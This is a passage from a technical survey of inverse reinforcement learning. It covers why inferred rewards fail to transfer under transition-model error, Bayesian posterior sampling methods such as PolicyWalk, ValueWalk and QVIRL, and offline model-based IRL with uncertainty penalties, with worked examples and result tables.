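The guarantees above allow any bounded reward r(s, a). Analysts often restrict the rewards to reduce ambiguity, and the guarantees can then fail. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives counterexamples for rewards that depend only on the state, rewards that must stay the same at every time step, and rewards under which the expert's action must be better than any other by a minimum margin. In each case, two transition models can be arbitrarily close while their restricted feasible sets stay a fixed distance apart. With the margin requirement, the estimated set can also be empty.

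In the three-state example, suppose that p is really 0.501, the analyst estimates 0.499, and only the good and bad states can have rewards, g and b. The expert takes action 1. As before, the true model implies g ≥ b and the estimated model implies g ≤ b. If rewards could also depend on the action, the analyst could keep g = 1 and b = 0 and explain the choice with a bonus of 0.0018 for action 1. A reward that depends only on the state cannot include this bonus, so a tiny error in p reverses the inferred preference.

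The reversal does no harm in the original environment, because the analyst also plans with the wrong probabilities. The two errors cancel, and the planner still chooses action 1. But if the analyst uses the reward b = 1, g = 0 in an environment where p is known to be exactly 0.9, the planner chooses action 2, which has a true return of 0.47 instead of the 4.26 from action 1.

### Why a tiny difference can defeat transfer

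Skalse and Abate prove a stronger negative result, for rewards r(s, a, s') that may also depend on the next state and have no size limit. The two-hospital example introduced their theorem, and the general construction is short. Let P₁ be the transition model in which the expert acts and P₂ the one in which the learned policy will run, and suppose they differ for some action a in some state s. Define

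f(s') = P₂(s' | s, a) − κ P₁(s' | s, a), with κ = Σ_s' P₁(s' | s, a) P₂(s' | s, a) / Σ_s' P₁(s' | s, a)².

The average of f is zero under P₁ and positive under P₂. Adding k · f(s') to the reward for taking a in s therefore leaves the expected reward under P₁ unchanged for every k, so the expert behaves the same way and demonstrations cannot reveal k. Under P₂, a large positive k makes the action look far better than it is, and a large negative k makes it look far worse. If the two models are very close, a k of larger magnitude produces the same error.

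Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies in the environment of interest, scale what remains to length one, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies identically, and exactly opposite rewards are at distance 1. Choosing a large positive k for one reward and a large negative k for another brings their distance as close to 1 as desired.

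A second theorem covers an analyst who infers the reward with a wrong transition model. However small the model's error, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true rewards, whichever environment is used to compare them. Because the assumed and real transition models differ, the comparison environment must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from the real one, two nearly opposite true rewards can produce the same demonstrations, and any single inferred reward is far from at least one of them. If it differs from the assumed one, two nearly opposite inferred rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. Similar theorems hold for errors in the discount factor γ, which researchers often choose by convention.

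### How the positive and negative results fit together

Only the positive results limit the size of the reward. A reward that depends only on s and a cannot include k · f(s'), but potential-based shaping can serve the same purpose. A shaping function h that has no effect under P₁ changes the reward under P₂ by γ Σ_s' (P₁ − P₂)(s' | s, a) h(s'). With rewards between 0 and 1, h cannot usefully exceed 1/(1 − γ), so this change is small when the two models are close. Without a limit on the reward, h can be as large as k.

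The distances differ too, since the error-propagation theorem bounds the absolute error, while Skalse and Abate measure error relative to the size of the difference between outcomes. An absolute error of 0.1 hardly matters if outcomes differ by 10, but it can reverse their ranking if they differ by 0.05.

An accurate feasible set contains a reward close to the true one, but it also contains many others, and an IRL algorithm may pick any of them. For example, the reward that is zero everywhere belongs to both the true and the estimated set. To guarantee that the inferred reward transfers to a second environment, Metelli and colleagues assume that every reward that explains the expert's behavior in the first would also explain what the expert would do in the second. They consider this assumption unavoidable when the expert acts in only one environment.

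The assumption fails in simple cases. In the three-state example, the expert may take action 1 to reach the good state or may like action 1 for its own sake. If p falls to 0.2 in the second environment, an expert who wants to reach the good state switches to action 2, but one who likes action 1 does not. Bounding the rewards does not help here, because both explanations involve modest rewards. Zhao and colleagues instead state conditions on how similar the two environments must be, and the number of samples they need grows as the environments become less similar.

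The finite bounds are a good reason for an analyst working with P̂ to use bounded rewards that depend on the state and action, but they do not justify trusting the inferred reward in a new environment.

### Demonstrations under several transition models

Watching the expert in more than one environment can rule out many of these rewards. In the earlier example, the treatment leads to recovery with probability 0.8 at one hospital and 0.75 at the other. Adding x to the reward for recovery and y to the reward for relapse leaves the treatment's expected reward unchanged at both hospitals only if 0.8x + 0.2y = 0 and 0.75x + 0.25y = 0. The only solution is x = y = 0.

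When the environments are similar, removing the ambiguity takes many decisions. The earlier adjustment of 1 and −4 lowers the treatment's expected reward at the second hospital by only 0.25. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 who was indifferent between two treatments would then choose this one 44% of the time instead of 50%, and detecting that change takes roughly 250 decisions. With more possible next states, removing this kind of ambiguity takes as many sufficiently different transition models as there are next states. Cao and colleagues' proof that two are enough is for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

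Less skilled experts also narrow the feasible set, by limiting how much worse an action can be than the optimal one. An optimal expert's choices show only that an avoided action is no better than the chosen one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds demonstrators whose maximum loss the analyst knows. Suppose an apprentice in the three-state example always takes action 2, and its return from the start state is at most 0.95 below the optimal return. With p = 0.7, g − b is then at most 0.5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) intersects such constraints from several imperfect demonstrators and needs no optimal one. Both methods limit the penalties c within a single environment, so they do not replace demonstrations under other transition models.

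### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Sometimes the analyst can choose the environment. For example, a robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose from a fixed list of transition models. It assumes a reward w · φ(s, a) and an expert who maximizes that reward plus an entropy bonus with a known coefficient, much as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

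Their method scores each transition model by how much it can still reveal about w. The score uses the second derivative of the expert's optimal value with respect to w. If this curvature is large in some direction, a small change of w in that direction visibly changes the expert's behaviour. If it is zero, as it is for potential-based shaping, demonstrations under that model reveal nothing about that direction. The method has two phases:

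1. Go through the available models in turn, collect m demonstrations under each, and fit w to all the data so far. Continue until the estimate is reliable.
2. At the current w, compare the curvature under each model with the total curvature from past rounds. Request demonstrations under the model that adds the most in a poorly covered direction, refit w, and repeat.

After n rounds, the largest loss across the available models is at most on the order of d₁d₂/(nm), ignoring logarithmic factors. d₂ is the number of reward directions that the available models can reveal together, and d₁ is a similar number adjusted for noise in the demonstrations. This bound is guaranteed only when the first phase takes up at most half of the rounds and m is not too large. The number of available models affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner instead kept cycling through the models, the number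 of models would replace d₂ in the bound.

With ten times as many demonstrations, this bound shrinks about tenfold, while the earlier bounds shrink only about threefold. The improvement comes from assuming an expert with an entropy bonus, whose policy changes smoothly with w, and the loss near the true w grows with the square of the error. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that cannot be identified from any listed model, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that term.

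Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available transition models. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new transition models after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of models, while in the "unevenly different" sets, some pairs were much closer than others. When all ten models provided the same information, choosing among them brought no benefit.

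| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method (environment design) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Models in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL under one fixed model | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions under one fixed model | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly different sets, most of the gain came from using several models, since taking them in turn did almost as well as choosing among them. IRL under a single model did worse than copying the expert's actions, even though the usual argument for inferring a reward is that a reward should transfer better than a copied policy.

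In a second test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss it reached with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same.

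The version that did best in both tests skips the first phase, so the guarantee does not cover it. The length of the first phase also depends on the unknown w, and the experiments set it to a third of the budget. A more serious limitation for robust IRL is that fitting w requires the expert's optimal value under every listed transition model, and the experiments used the exact models. With estimated models, the learner would again be fitting a reward to the wrong transition probabilities, but in several environments at once.

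## Drawing posterior samples of the reward parameters

Demonstrations rarely single out one reward, so Bayesian IRL keeps many and weights each by its plausibility. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert's choices as evidence that updates a prior over rewards. For reward parameters w and demonstrations D, the posterior is

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Π exp(β Q*(s, a; w)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q*(s, a'; w)),

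where the product runs over every state-action pair (s, a) in the demonstrations.

The prior p(w) expresses what the analyst knows beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over a bounded range for an analyst who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most rewards are probably near zero, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends if a few goal states stand out. In their simulated adventure games, a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states recovered the rewards more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

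### The sampling loop

The posterior has no simple formula, because Q* depends on w through a planning problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead takes a random walk through the possible rewards, and in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, works roughly as follows:

1. Start from some w and solve the MDP for Q*.
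2. Propose a new w' a small random step away from w.
3. Solve the MDP again to get Q* under w'.
4. Compute the acceptance ratio, which is the prior times the likelihood at w', divided by the same product at w.
5. Move to w' with probability min(1, ratio). Otherwise stay at w and record it again. Return to step 2.

Step 3 takes the most computation. PolicyWalk reduces this work by keeping the current optimal policy, which often remains optimal after a small change in the reward parameters and otherwise needs only a few updates.

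In the three-state example, suppose an expert with β = 1 chose action 1 in 73 of 100 decisions. The analyst estimates p as 0.7, and the prior for g − b, the reward difference between the good and bad states, is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The log-odds of action 1 are 0.9(2p − 1)(g − b), or 0.36(g − b). A proposed step from g − b = 2 to g − b = 3 has an acceptance ratio of 1.5, so the chain always accepts it. The chain accepts the reverse step 65% of the time.

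Doubling w doubles every Q-value, so the likelihood depends only on the product of β and w. If the expert never makes a mistake, the likelihood keeps rising as w grows, so under a flat prior with no bounds the chain drifts toward ever larger rewards. The analyst can fix β and bound the rewards, or normalize w to length one and let β alone measure the expert's reliability. With normalized weights, step 2 adds random noise to w and rescales the result to length one.

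Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with N states and a uniform prior, the chain gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps if no reward exceeds a bound of order 1/N. They consider this bound harmless because rescaling a reward leaves its optimal policy unchanged. However, at a fixed β, rewards that small hardly affect the expert's choices, so the proof only covers posteriors close to the prior.

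The first samples depend on the arbitrary starting point, so the analyst discards them as burn-in. Successive samples also resemble each other, so thinning keeps only one in every few. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 100 warm-up steps and 200 further samples, generally thinned to 50. Thinning loses some information, but it saves time if a planner has to evaluate each policy under every sample.

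### Three ways to handle an uncertain transition model

Steps 1 and 3 both plan with a transition model, so every likelihood evaluation depends on it. Ramachandran and Amir assume that this model is known and do not address how robust the inferred reward is when the expert and the learner face different transitions. If the analyst uses P̂ throughout, the chain explores rewards that explain the behaviour under P̂ and misses those that would explain it under a slightly different model.

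Suppose that the estimate of 0.7 comes from only 10 recorded outcomes of action 1, 7 of them good, and that the analyst knows action 2 swaps the two probabilities. There are three ways to proceed:

- **Plug in P̂.** Run one chain with p fixed at 0.7.
- **Draw P, then the rewards.** Draw p from its Dirichlet posterior given the 10 outcomes, run a separate chain for each draw, and keep the same number of samples from each.
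- **Sample both jointly.** Let each step of one chain change both p and the rewards, and include the probability of the recorded outcomes in the acceptance ratio.

With a uniform prior on p, these give approximately:

| Method | 95% interval for g − b | Probability that b exceeds g |
|---|---|---|
| Plug in P̂ | 1.4 to 3.8 | almost 0 |
| Draw P, then the rewards | −7 to 8 | 11% |
| Sample both jointly | −4 to 6 | 5% |

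The plug-in interval is much too narrow. Under the joint posterior, it has only about a 69% probability of containing the true difference. More demonstrations would lower this probability, because they narrow the interval without correcting the error in p.

Joint sampling gives a narrower range than drawing P first because the expert's choices are also evidence about p. If p were close to one half, the two actions would have almost the same effect, and only a very large reward difference could explain why the expert preferred action 1 so clearly. The prior makes such a difference unlikely, so joint sampling gives less weight to values of p near one half.

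All three methods assume that the expert planned with the transition model used in the calculation. The plug-in method therefore assumes that the expert believed P̂, an estimate from the analyst's own records. The other two, drawing P first and joint sampling, assume that the expert knew the true dynamics. If the expert was mistaken about them, both methods distort the rewards, but only joint sampling also distorts the estimate of P.

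The plug-in method takes the least computation, with a single chain. Drawing P first requires a new chain, with its own burn-in, for each draw of P, although the chains can run in parallel. Joint sampling needs only one chain, but in a far larger space. For the hospital data described earlier, with 36 states and 4 treatments, it would add 5,040 free transition probabilities to the 144 rewards. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm for joint sampling in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but their main experiments use either exact dynamics or single recorded transitions.

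Wei and colleagues estimated the reward and dynamics jointly, using the expert's choices to help infer both. They looked for the most probable values instead of drawing samples. On a 25-square grid, joint estimation placed 43% of the estimated goal probability on the true goal when the recorded transitions had a moderate weight in the objective, compared with 36% when the dynamics were fixed in advance. When the transitions had almost no weight, joint estimation placed only 21% there.

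Another option is to do without an explicit transition model. Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, estimates preferences and values directly from recorded behaviour. This avoids committing to P̂, but it gives a robust planner no set of plausible transition models.

### The mean, the most probable reward and the full set

Many applications reduce the samples to one reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions two common choices, the posterior mean and the most probable reward, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the transition model is known, the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return over the posterior. This is because the return of a fixed policy, r · u, is linear in the reward, so averaging the returns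 gives the same result as averaging the rewards first.

This policy may not be optimal under any plausible reward. Suppose a patient is in a state that the expert never encountered, and two rewards are equally plausible. Drug A is worth 1 and drug B is worth 0 under one reward, and the values are reversed under the other. Drug C is worth 0.6 under both. The mean reward gives A and B 0.5 each, so the planner chooses C, although C is not the best drug under either reward. C is a reasonable hedge here because it has the highest expected value and avoids the risk of getting 0.

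The policy computed from the posterior mean can also contradict the observed behaviour. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim describe a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always takes the first action. Choi and Kim restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so an estimate can only be too low at the right end, while at the left end it has more room to be too high than too low. The posterior mean therefore makes returning to the left end look too attractive. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the policy for the mean reward differs from the expert's in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior it differs in two states, whereas the MAP reward gives the expert's policy in both cases.

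The rewards that make the expert's policy optimal under one known transition model form a convex set, so if every sample were in that set, their mean would be too. The Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes by the expert, so some samples fall outside the set and can move the mean outside it as well.

Choi and Kim's larger tests on grids do not settle which summary is better. In one, with 36 reward weights and the correct Gaussian prior, the value of the policy for the MAP reward was 0.16 below the expert's, while that of the policy for the mean reward was 2.21 below. In another, with 64 weights and a uniform prior, the shortfalls were 1.63 for the MAP reward and 0.35 for the mean.

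Averaging is riskier when the transition model also varies between samples. In the three-state example, one sample might have p = 0.7 and g − b = 1, and another p = 0.4 and g − b = −3. Action 1 is optimal under both samples, but action 2 is optimal under their averages, p = 0.55 and g − b = −1. The analyst should therefore store each reward with the transition model that produced it.

The full set of samples also shows which rewards depend on each other. In a nine-state grid that Bajgar and colleagues studied, the expert walks to a square that ends the episode. This square may have a positive reward, or the expert may be escaping negative rewards elsewhere, so the square's sampled reward is negative only when other rewards are negative too. Separate averages or intervals for each reward would not show this dependence.

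### A centroid that needs no transition model

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, replace sampling with a formula for the average, or centroid, of a bounded part of the feasible reward set. They first show that the usual uniform prior over a box of rewards favours some policies before the analyst sees any demonstrations, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the box. They limit the values and the penalties for avoided actions instead of the rewards, and choose the limits so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the resulting reward set.

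The result follows from the earlier recipe for feasible rewards, which combines state values V with penalties c for avoided actions. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero and every term that contains P disappears. Only the average penalty remains. After rescaling, the centroid for an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given state is 1 for that action and 0 for the others. For a Boltzmann expert, it is

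log [π(a | s) / max_a' π(a' | s)].

In the three-state example, this gives 0 for action 1 and about −0.99 for action 2, whatever the value of p.

Errors in P̂ do not affect the centroid, and estimating it takes little data. With an optimal expert and 20 states, about 120 trajectories are enough to recover it exactly with 95% confidence, provided that each trajectory has at least 20 steps and every state the expert can reach appears in at least 5% of the trajectories.

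On the other hand, the centroid assigns value to the expert's actions regardless of where they lead, as if the expert in the three-state example liked action 1 for its own sake. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every movement in a simulated grid, a planner using the centroid repeated the expert's actions as far as possible. The method thus avoids errors in P̂ by not using the transitions, which could provide information about the expert's goals.

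### Making the samples cheaper

Bajgar and colleagues speed up MCMC by reversing the order of the calculation. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but getting back takes one step:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) max_a' Q*(s', a').

ValueWalk proposes Q-values, computes the rewards they imply and evaluates the prior at those rewards. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables, although leaving it out made little difference in practice. Because this calculation doesn't require solving a planning problem, ValueWalk can also use the gradient of the posterior to propose Q-values that are far from the current sample but still plausible.

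On a grid with 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds for each effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk. Adding gradient-based proposals to PolicyWalk cut its time to 18 seconds. The two methods produced matching posteriors on a small grid. But ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart.

Variational inference is faster because it replaces sampling with optimization. It finds the distribution in a simple family, often Gaussian, that best approximates the posterior. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, takes 1 to 5 minutes on the same control tasks. However, it learns only one estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to that estimate, so it greatly understates the uncertainty about the rewards.

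Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two ideas in a method called QVIRL, which learns a Gaussian distribution over the Q-values themselves. It has four parts:

1. **Represent the Q-values.** A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of Q*, along with a short vector called an embedding. Similar embeddings give correlated Q-values. These correlations matter because adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state does not change the expert's choices, so demonstrations reveal differences between Q-values better than their levels.
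2. **Score the demonstrations.** QVIRL averages the Boltzmann probability of each choice over the uncertain Q-values, using an approximation. With two actions, it divides the usual log-odds by √(1 + 3β²v/π²), where v is the variance of the difference in Q-value and π is the number 3.14. If β = 2 and the means differ by 1, the better action has a probability of 88% when v = 0 but only 70% when v = 4.
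3. **Work out the rewards.** The same one-step equation as in ValueWalk turns Q-values into rewards. It contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method from 1961 that takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.
4. **Train the network.** The training makes the demonstrations probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

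The 2026 paper tests the accuracy of this approximation on 100 random grids with 64 states each. The learner receives five demonstrations of up to five steps from a Boltzmann expert with β = 2. The reference posterior consists of 5,000 samples drawn with ValueWalk.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward lies inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability lies inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
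| Distance from the reference posterior over rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from the reference prediction of the expert's policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's 90% intervals miss it nearly half the time, even though AVRIL had the advantage of having its main setting tuned against the reference posterior on separate grids. AVRIL is sensitive to this setting: on a nine-state grid, changing it from 0.2 to 0.5 removed almost all the uncertainty, and changing it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

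QVIRL can have good average coverage without reproducing the reference posterior. Intervals that are too wide in some states and too narrow in others can still cover 90% overall, and QVIRL's predictions of the expert's policy are only slightly closer to the reference than AVRIL's.

QVIRL also works on problems too large for MCMC. With 20 demonstrations from raw screen images, it scored 19.7 in the video game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that provides no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. There is no reference posterior for these games, so the scores are little evidence of whether the uncertainty estimates are right. In continuous environments, QVIRL usually estimates the average over next states from a single recorded transition, which is exact only when outcomes are deterministic.

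In the coverage tests, the learner knew the exact transition probabilities and the correct β, and its prior matched the distribution of the true rewards. An exact posterior should achieve about 90% coverage under these favourable conditions, so the tests measure the quality of QVIRL's approximation but not the effect of estimating the transition model. In another experiment in the paper, which varied β, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. When the transition model is uncertain, an analyst could draw several models from the Dirichlet posterior and train QVIRL once for each, which would still take far less computation than running a full MCMC chain for every draw.

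## Learning the reward from a fixed dataset with an imperfect model

Sampling many rewards takes a lot of computation, so most methods for robots and other systems with continuous states look for a single reward. They usually work from two fixed datasets. The transition dataset contains many records of a state, an action and the next state, often from mediocre policies, and the expert dataset contains a few demonstrations. The standard procedure has two stages:

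1. Fit the nominal model P̂ to the transition dataset. For continuous states this is usually an ensemble of neural networks, which researchers often call a world model.
2. Keep P̂ fixed and alternate between two updates. The policy update improves a simulated learner under the current reward. The reward update raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes.

The reward stops changing once the learner, in simulation, visits the same places as often as the expert did in reality.

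### How the policy exploits the model

A policy trained inside a learned model can produce trajectories that earn a high reward only because the model is wrong. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this model exploitation. When the reward is known, model exploitation leads to a bad policy. In IRL it also distorts the learned reward, because the reward update compares the expert's real trajectories with the learner's simulated ones.

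Suppose the three-state example has a third action, which leads to the good state with probability 0.1. The expert always takes action 1, but the analyst estimates this probability as 0.95 because of a few lucky records of action 3. The other estimates are correct. Only the good and bad states can have rewards, g and b. At g = 1 and b = 0, a learner that maximizes its return in P̂ takes action 3 and makes 4.50 discounted visits to the good state, compared with 3.32 for the expert. The reward update therefore lowers g and raises b, although the expert was trying to reach the good state.

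With the entropy bonus of maximum causal entropy IRL, the updates stop at g − b = 0.80, where the learner takes action 3 in 41% of its decisions. At that point, the learner reaches the good state in P̂ exactly as often as the expert. In reality, if the good state is worth 1, the learner earns 1.68, about half the expert's 3.32. With the correct probability for action 3, g − b would have kept growing until the learner took action 1 almost every time.

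### Penalizing uncertain state-action pairs

The usual remedy comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on fixed datasets with a known reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives its general form as r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, a penalty for taking action 3 has these effects:

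| Penalty | Inferred g − b | Decisions for action 3 | Return in P̂, before the penalty | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 41% | 3.32 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 22% | 3.32 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 9.35 | 5% | 3.32 | 3.11 |

The penalty helps, but it also changes the inferred reward. A learner that takes action 3 less often needs a stronger preference for the good state to match the expert, and this larger g − b offsets part of the penalty.

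This makes it harder to choose a penalty that is large enough. *WOMBET* (2026), which plans with a known reward, defines the one-step bias of a model as the expected value of the next state under P̂ minus the same expectation under P. The sum of these biases over a simulated trajectory accounts for the whole gap between a policy's simulated and true returns. If the penalty is at least as large as the discounted bias everywhere, the penalized return in P̂ cannot exceed the true return. But in IRL, the values change with every reward update. In the example, the penalty needed for action 3 is 0.6 when g − b is 0.80 and 7.2 when g − b is 9.35, so even the penalty of 5 becomes too small.

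### Offline ML-IRL

Offline ML-IRL, which Zeng, Li and colleagues introduced in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), builds such a penalty into a maximum-likelihood problem. It chooses the reward parameters θ to

maximize E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where π_θ is the policy that maximizes

E_P̂[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ].

H is the entropy of the policy's choice in a state, and U is zero or negative, with larger penalties where P̂ is less certain. One version of U, from the earlier method MOPO, is minus the size of the largest covariance matrix that any ensemble member predicts. This version penalizes the noise that the networks predict in the outcome, whereas the textbook describes MOPO-style penalties as typically based on disagreement between networks. It therefore also discourages actions whose outcomes are random but well understood,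 which could matter a great deal in medicine, though it matters little in deterministic simulators.

The likelihood is hard to optimize directly because the expert acted under P and the learner acts under P̂. Zeng and colleagues separate the two. The policy satisfies log π_θ(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q contains the expected value of the next state under P̂. Along an expert trajectory, the next step subtracts the value of the state that actually followed, which came from P. If the models agree, these terms cancel on average and leave

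E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] − E[ V_θ(s₀) ].

Offline ML-IRL maximizes this simpler objective. It differs from the true likelihood by at most a constant times the average L1 error of P̂ over the state-action pairs that the expert visits. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit P̂ to the transition dataset and compute U.
2. Improve the policy for a short time in P̂ under r_θ + U. The experiments used 20 simulated episodes.
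3. Draw one expert trajectory, and simulate one trajectory of the current policy in P̂.
4. Compute the discounted sum of reward gradients along each trajectory. Move θ in the direction of the expert's sum minus the learner's, and return to step 2.

After K rounds with a suitable step size, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√K, plus an error from approximating the Q-values. If the reward is linear in known features, any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum of the simpler objective. With enough data on the state-action pairs the expert visits, the learned policy is then close to the expert's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the expert's states.

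That last result assumes some reward in the chosen family makes the expert's policy optimal in the penalized model. The three-state example violates this assumption when there is no penalty. P̂ is exact for the only action the expert takes, yet no finite choice of g and b gives action 1 a probability above 34%. Good data on the expert's actions are therefore not enough if the reward family is too restricted.

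An unrestricted reward r_θ, which can take any value at every state-action pair, can cancel the penalty U, so the best-fitting policy is the same as without a penalty. The inferred reward then exceeds the unpenalized solution by the most where the model is least certain. The penalty works only because practical rewards have limited flexibility and training stops before they can cancel it. Zeng and colleagues used a small neural network as the reward and updated it one gradient step at a time.

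### The 2023 robot experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using transition data from the public D4RL collection. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything such a policy encountered during training, and "medium-expert" adds a million transitions from an expert policy to the medium data. They compared the method with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning; ValueDICE, an imitation method; and CLARE, a model-based IRL method (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The table shows average returns with 5,000 expert transitions (five trajectories).

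| Robot | Transition data | Offline ML-IRL | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
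| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL clearly did best on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on Hopper with medium data it did worse than copying the expert. Its best results came from the medium-expert dataset, which gave the model a million transitions from expert behaviour to train on. Many applications have no such dataset. With it, a single demonstrated trajectory was enough for a return of 10,812 on HalfCheetah. In another test, Zeng and colleagues learned a reward with the medium-expert data, used it to label the medium-replay transitions, and trained a new policy on them. This policy did about as well as one trained by running the whole method on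 the medium-replay data. The test shows that the reward transfers between datasets, but it gives little evidence of whether the reward transfers to a new transition model, because the robot's physics stayed the same.

### Caution in the reward: CLARE and pessimistic estimates

CLARE makes the reward update cautious. It raises the reward on the expert's transitions and on other recorded transitions where the model seems accurate, and lowers it on simulated ones. This trains the learner to match a weighted mix of the expert's behaviour and the rest of the data.

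Yue and colleagues derive the weights from a bound on the learner's loss relative to the expert. The bound adds the model error along the learner's simulated path, multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), to the distance between the learner's and the expert's visit distributions. To minimize the bound, the learner follows the expert except where the model is too inaccurate. At γ = 0.99, this rule avoids a state-action pair that the expert visits if P̂ misplaces only about one percentage point more probability there than at the best-modelled pair. Because the true error is unknown, the practical version uses predicted noise and a threshold that the user tunes.

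In their own tests of CLARE, Yue and colleagues used mixed datasets of 10,000 transitions, half of them from the expert. CLARE scored 3,613 on Walker2d when the other half was medium data. The score of 237 in the table comes from a setting with 5,000 expert transitions and a million mediocre ones. Zeng and colleagues argue that CLARE mostly imitates the mediocre policy in that setting.

The two papers also report different results for simpler combinations of IRL and an offline planner. Yue and colleagues used COMBO as the planner inside maximum entropy IRL, and the combination never scored above 114 in 12 tests. Offline ML-IRL, a similar combination that uses MOPO, worked well. The amount of data may explain some of the difference, since Yue and colleagues trained their models on only 10,000 transitions.

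The pessimistic method of Zhao and colleagues works with finitely many states and has a clearer guarantee. It starts from the usual formula for a feasible reward and subtracts a penalty b(s, a) that covers the likely errors in P̂ and the estimated expert policy. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. With high probability, the resulting estimate r̂ never exceeds the true reward r built from the same values and action penalties.

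Because the error is one-sided, a policy's return under r is at least its return under r̂, so the planner cannot choose a policy because its return was overestimated. If r̂ also gives some near-optimal policy almost its true return, the policy that is best under r̂ is near-optimal too. Unlike U in Offline ML-IRL, the penalty remains part of the reported reward, so an analyst who uses that reward elsewhere also carries over pessimism based on the original dataset.

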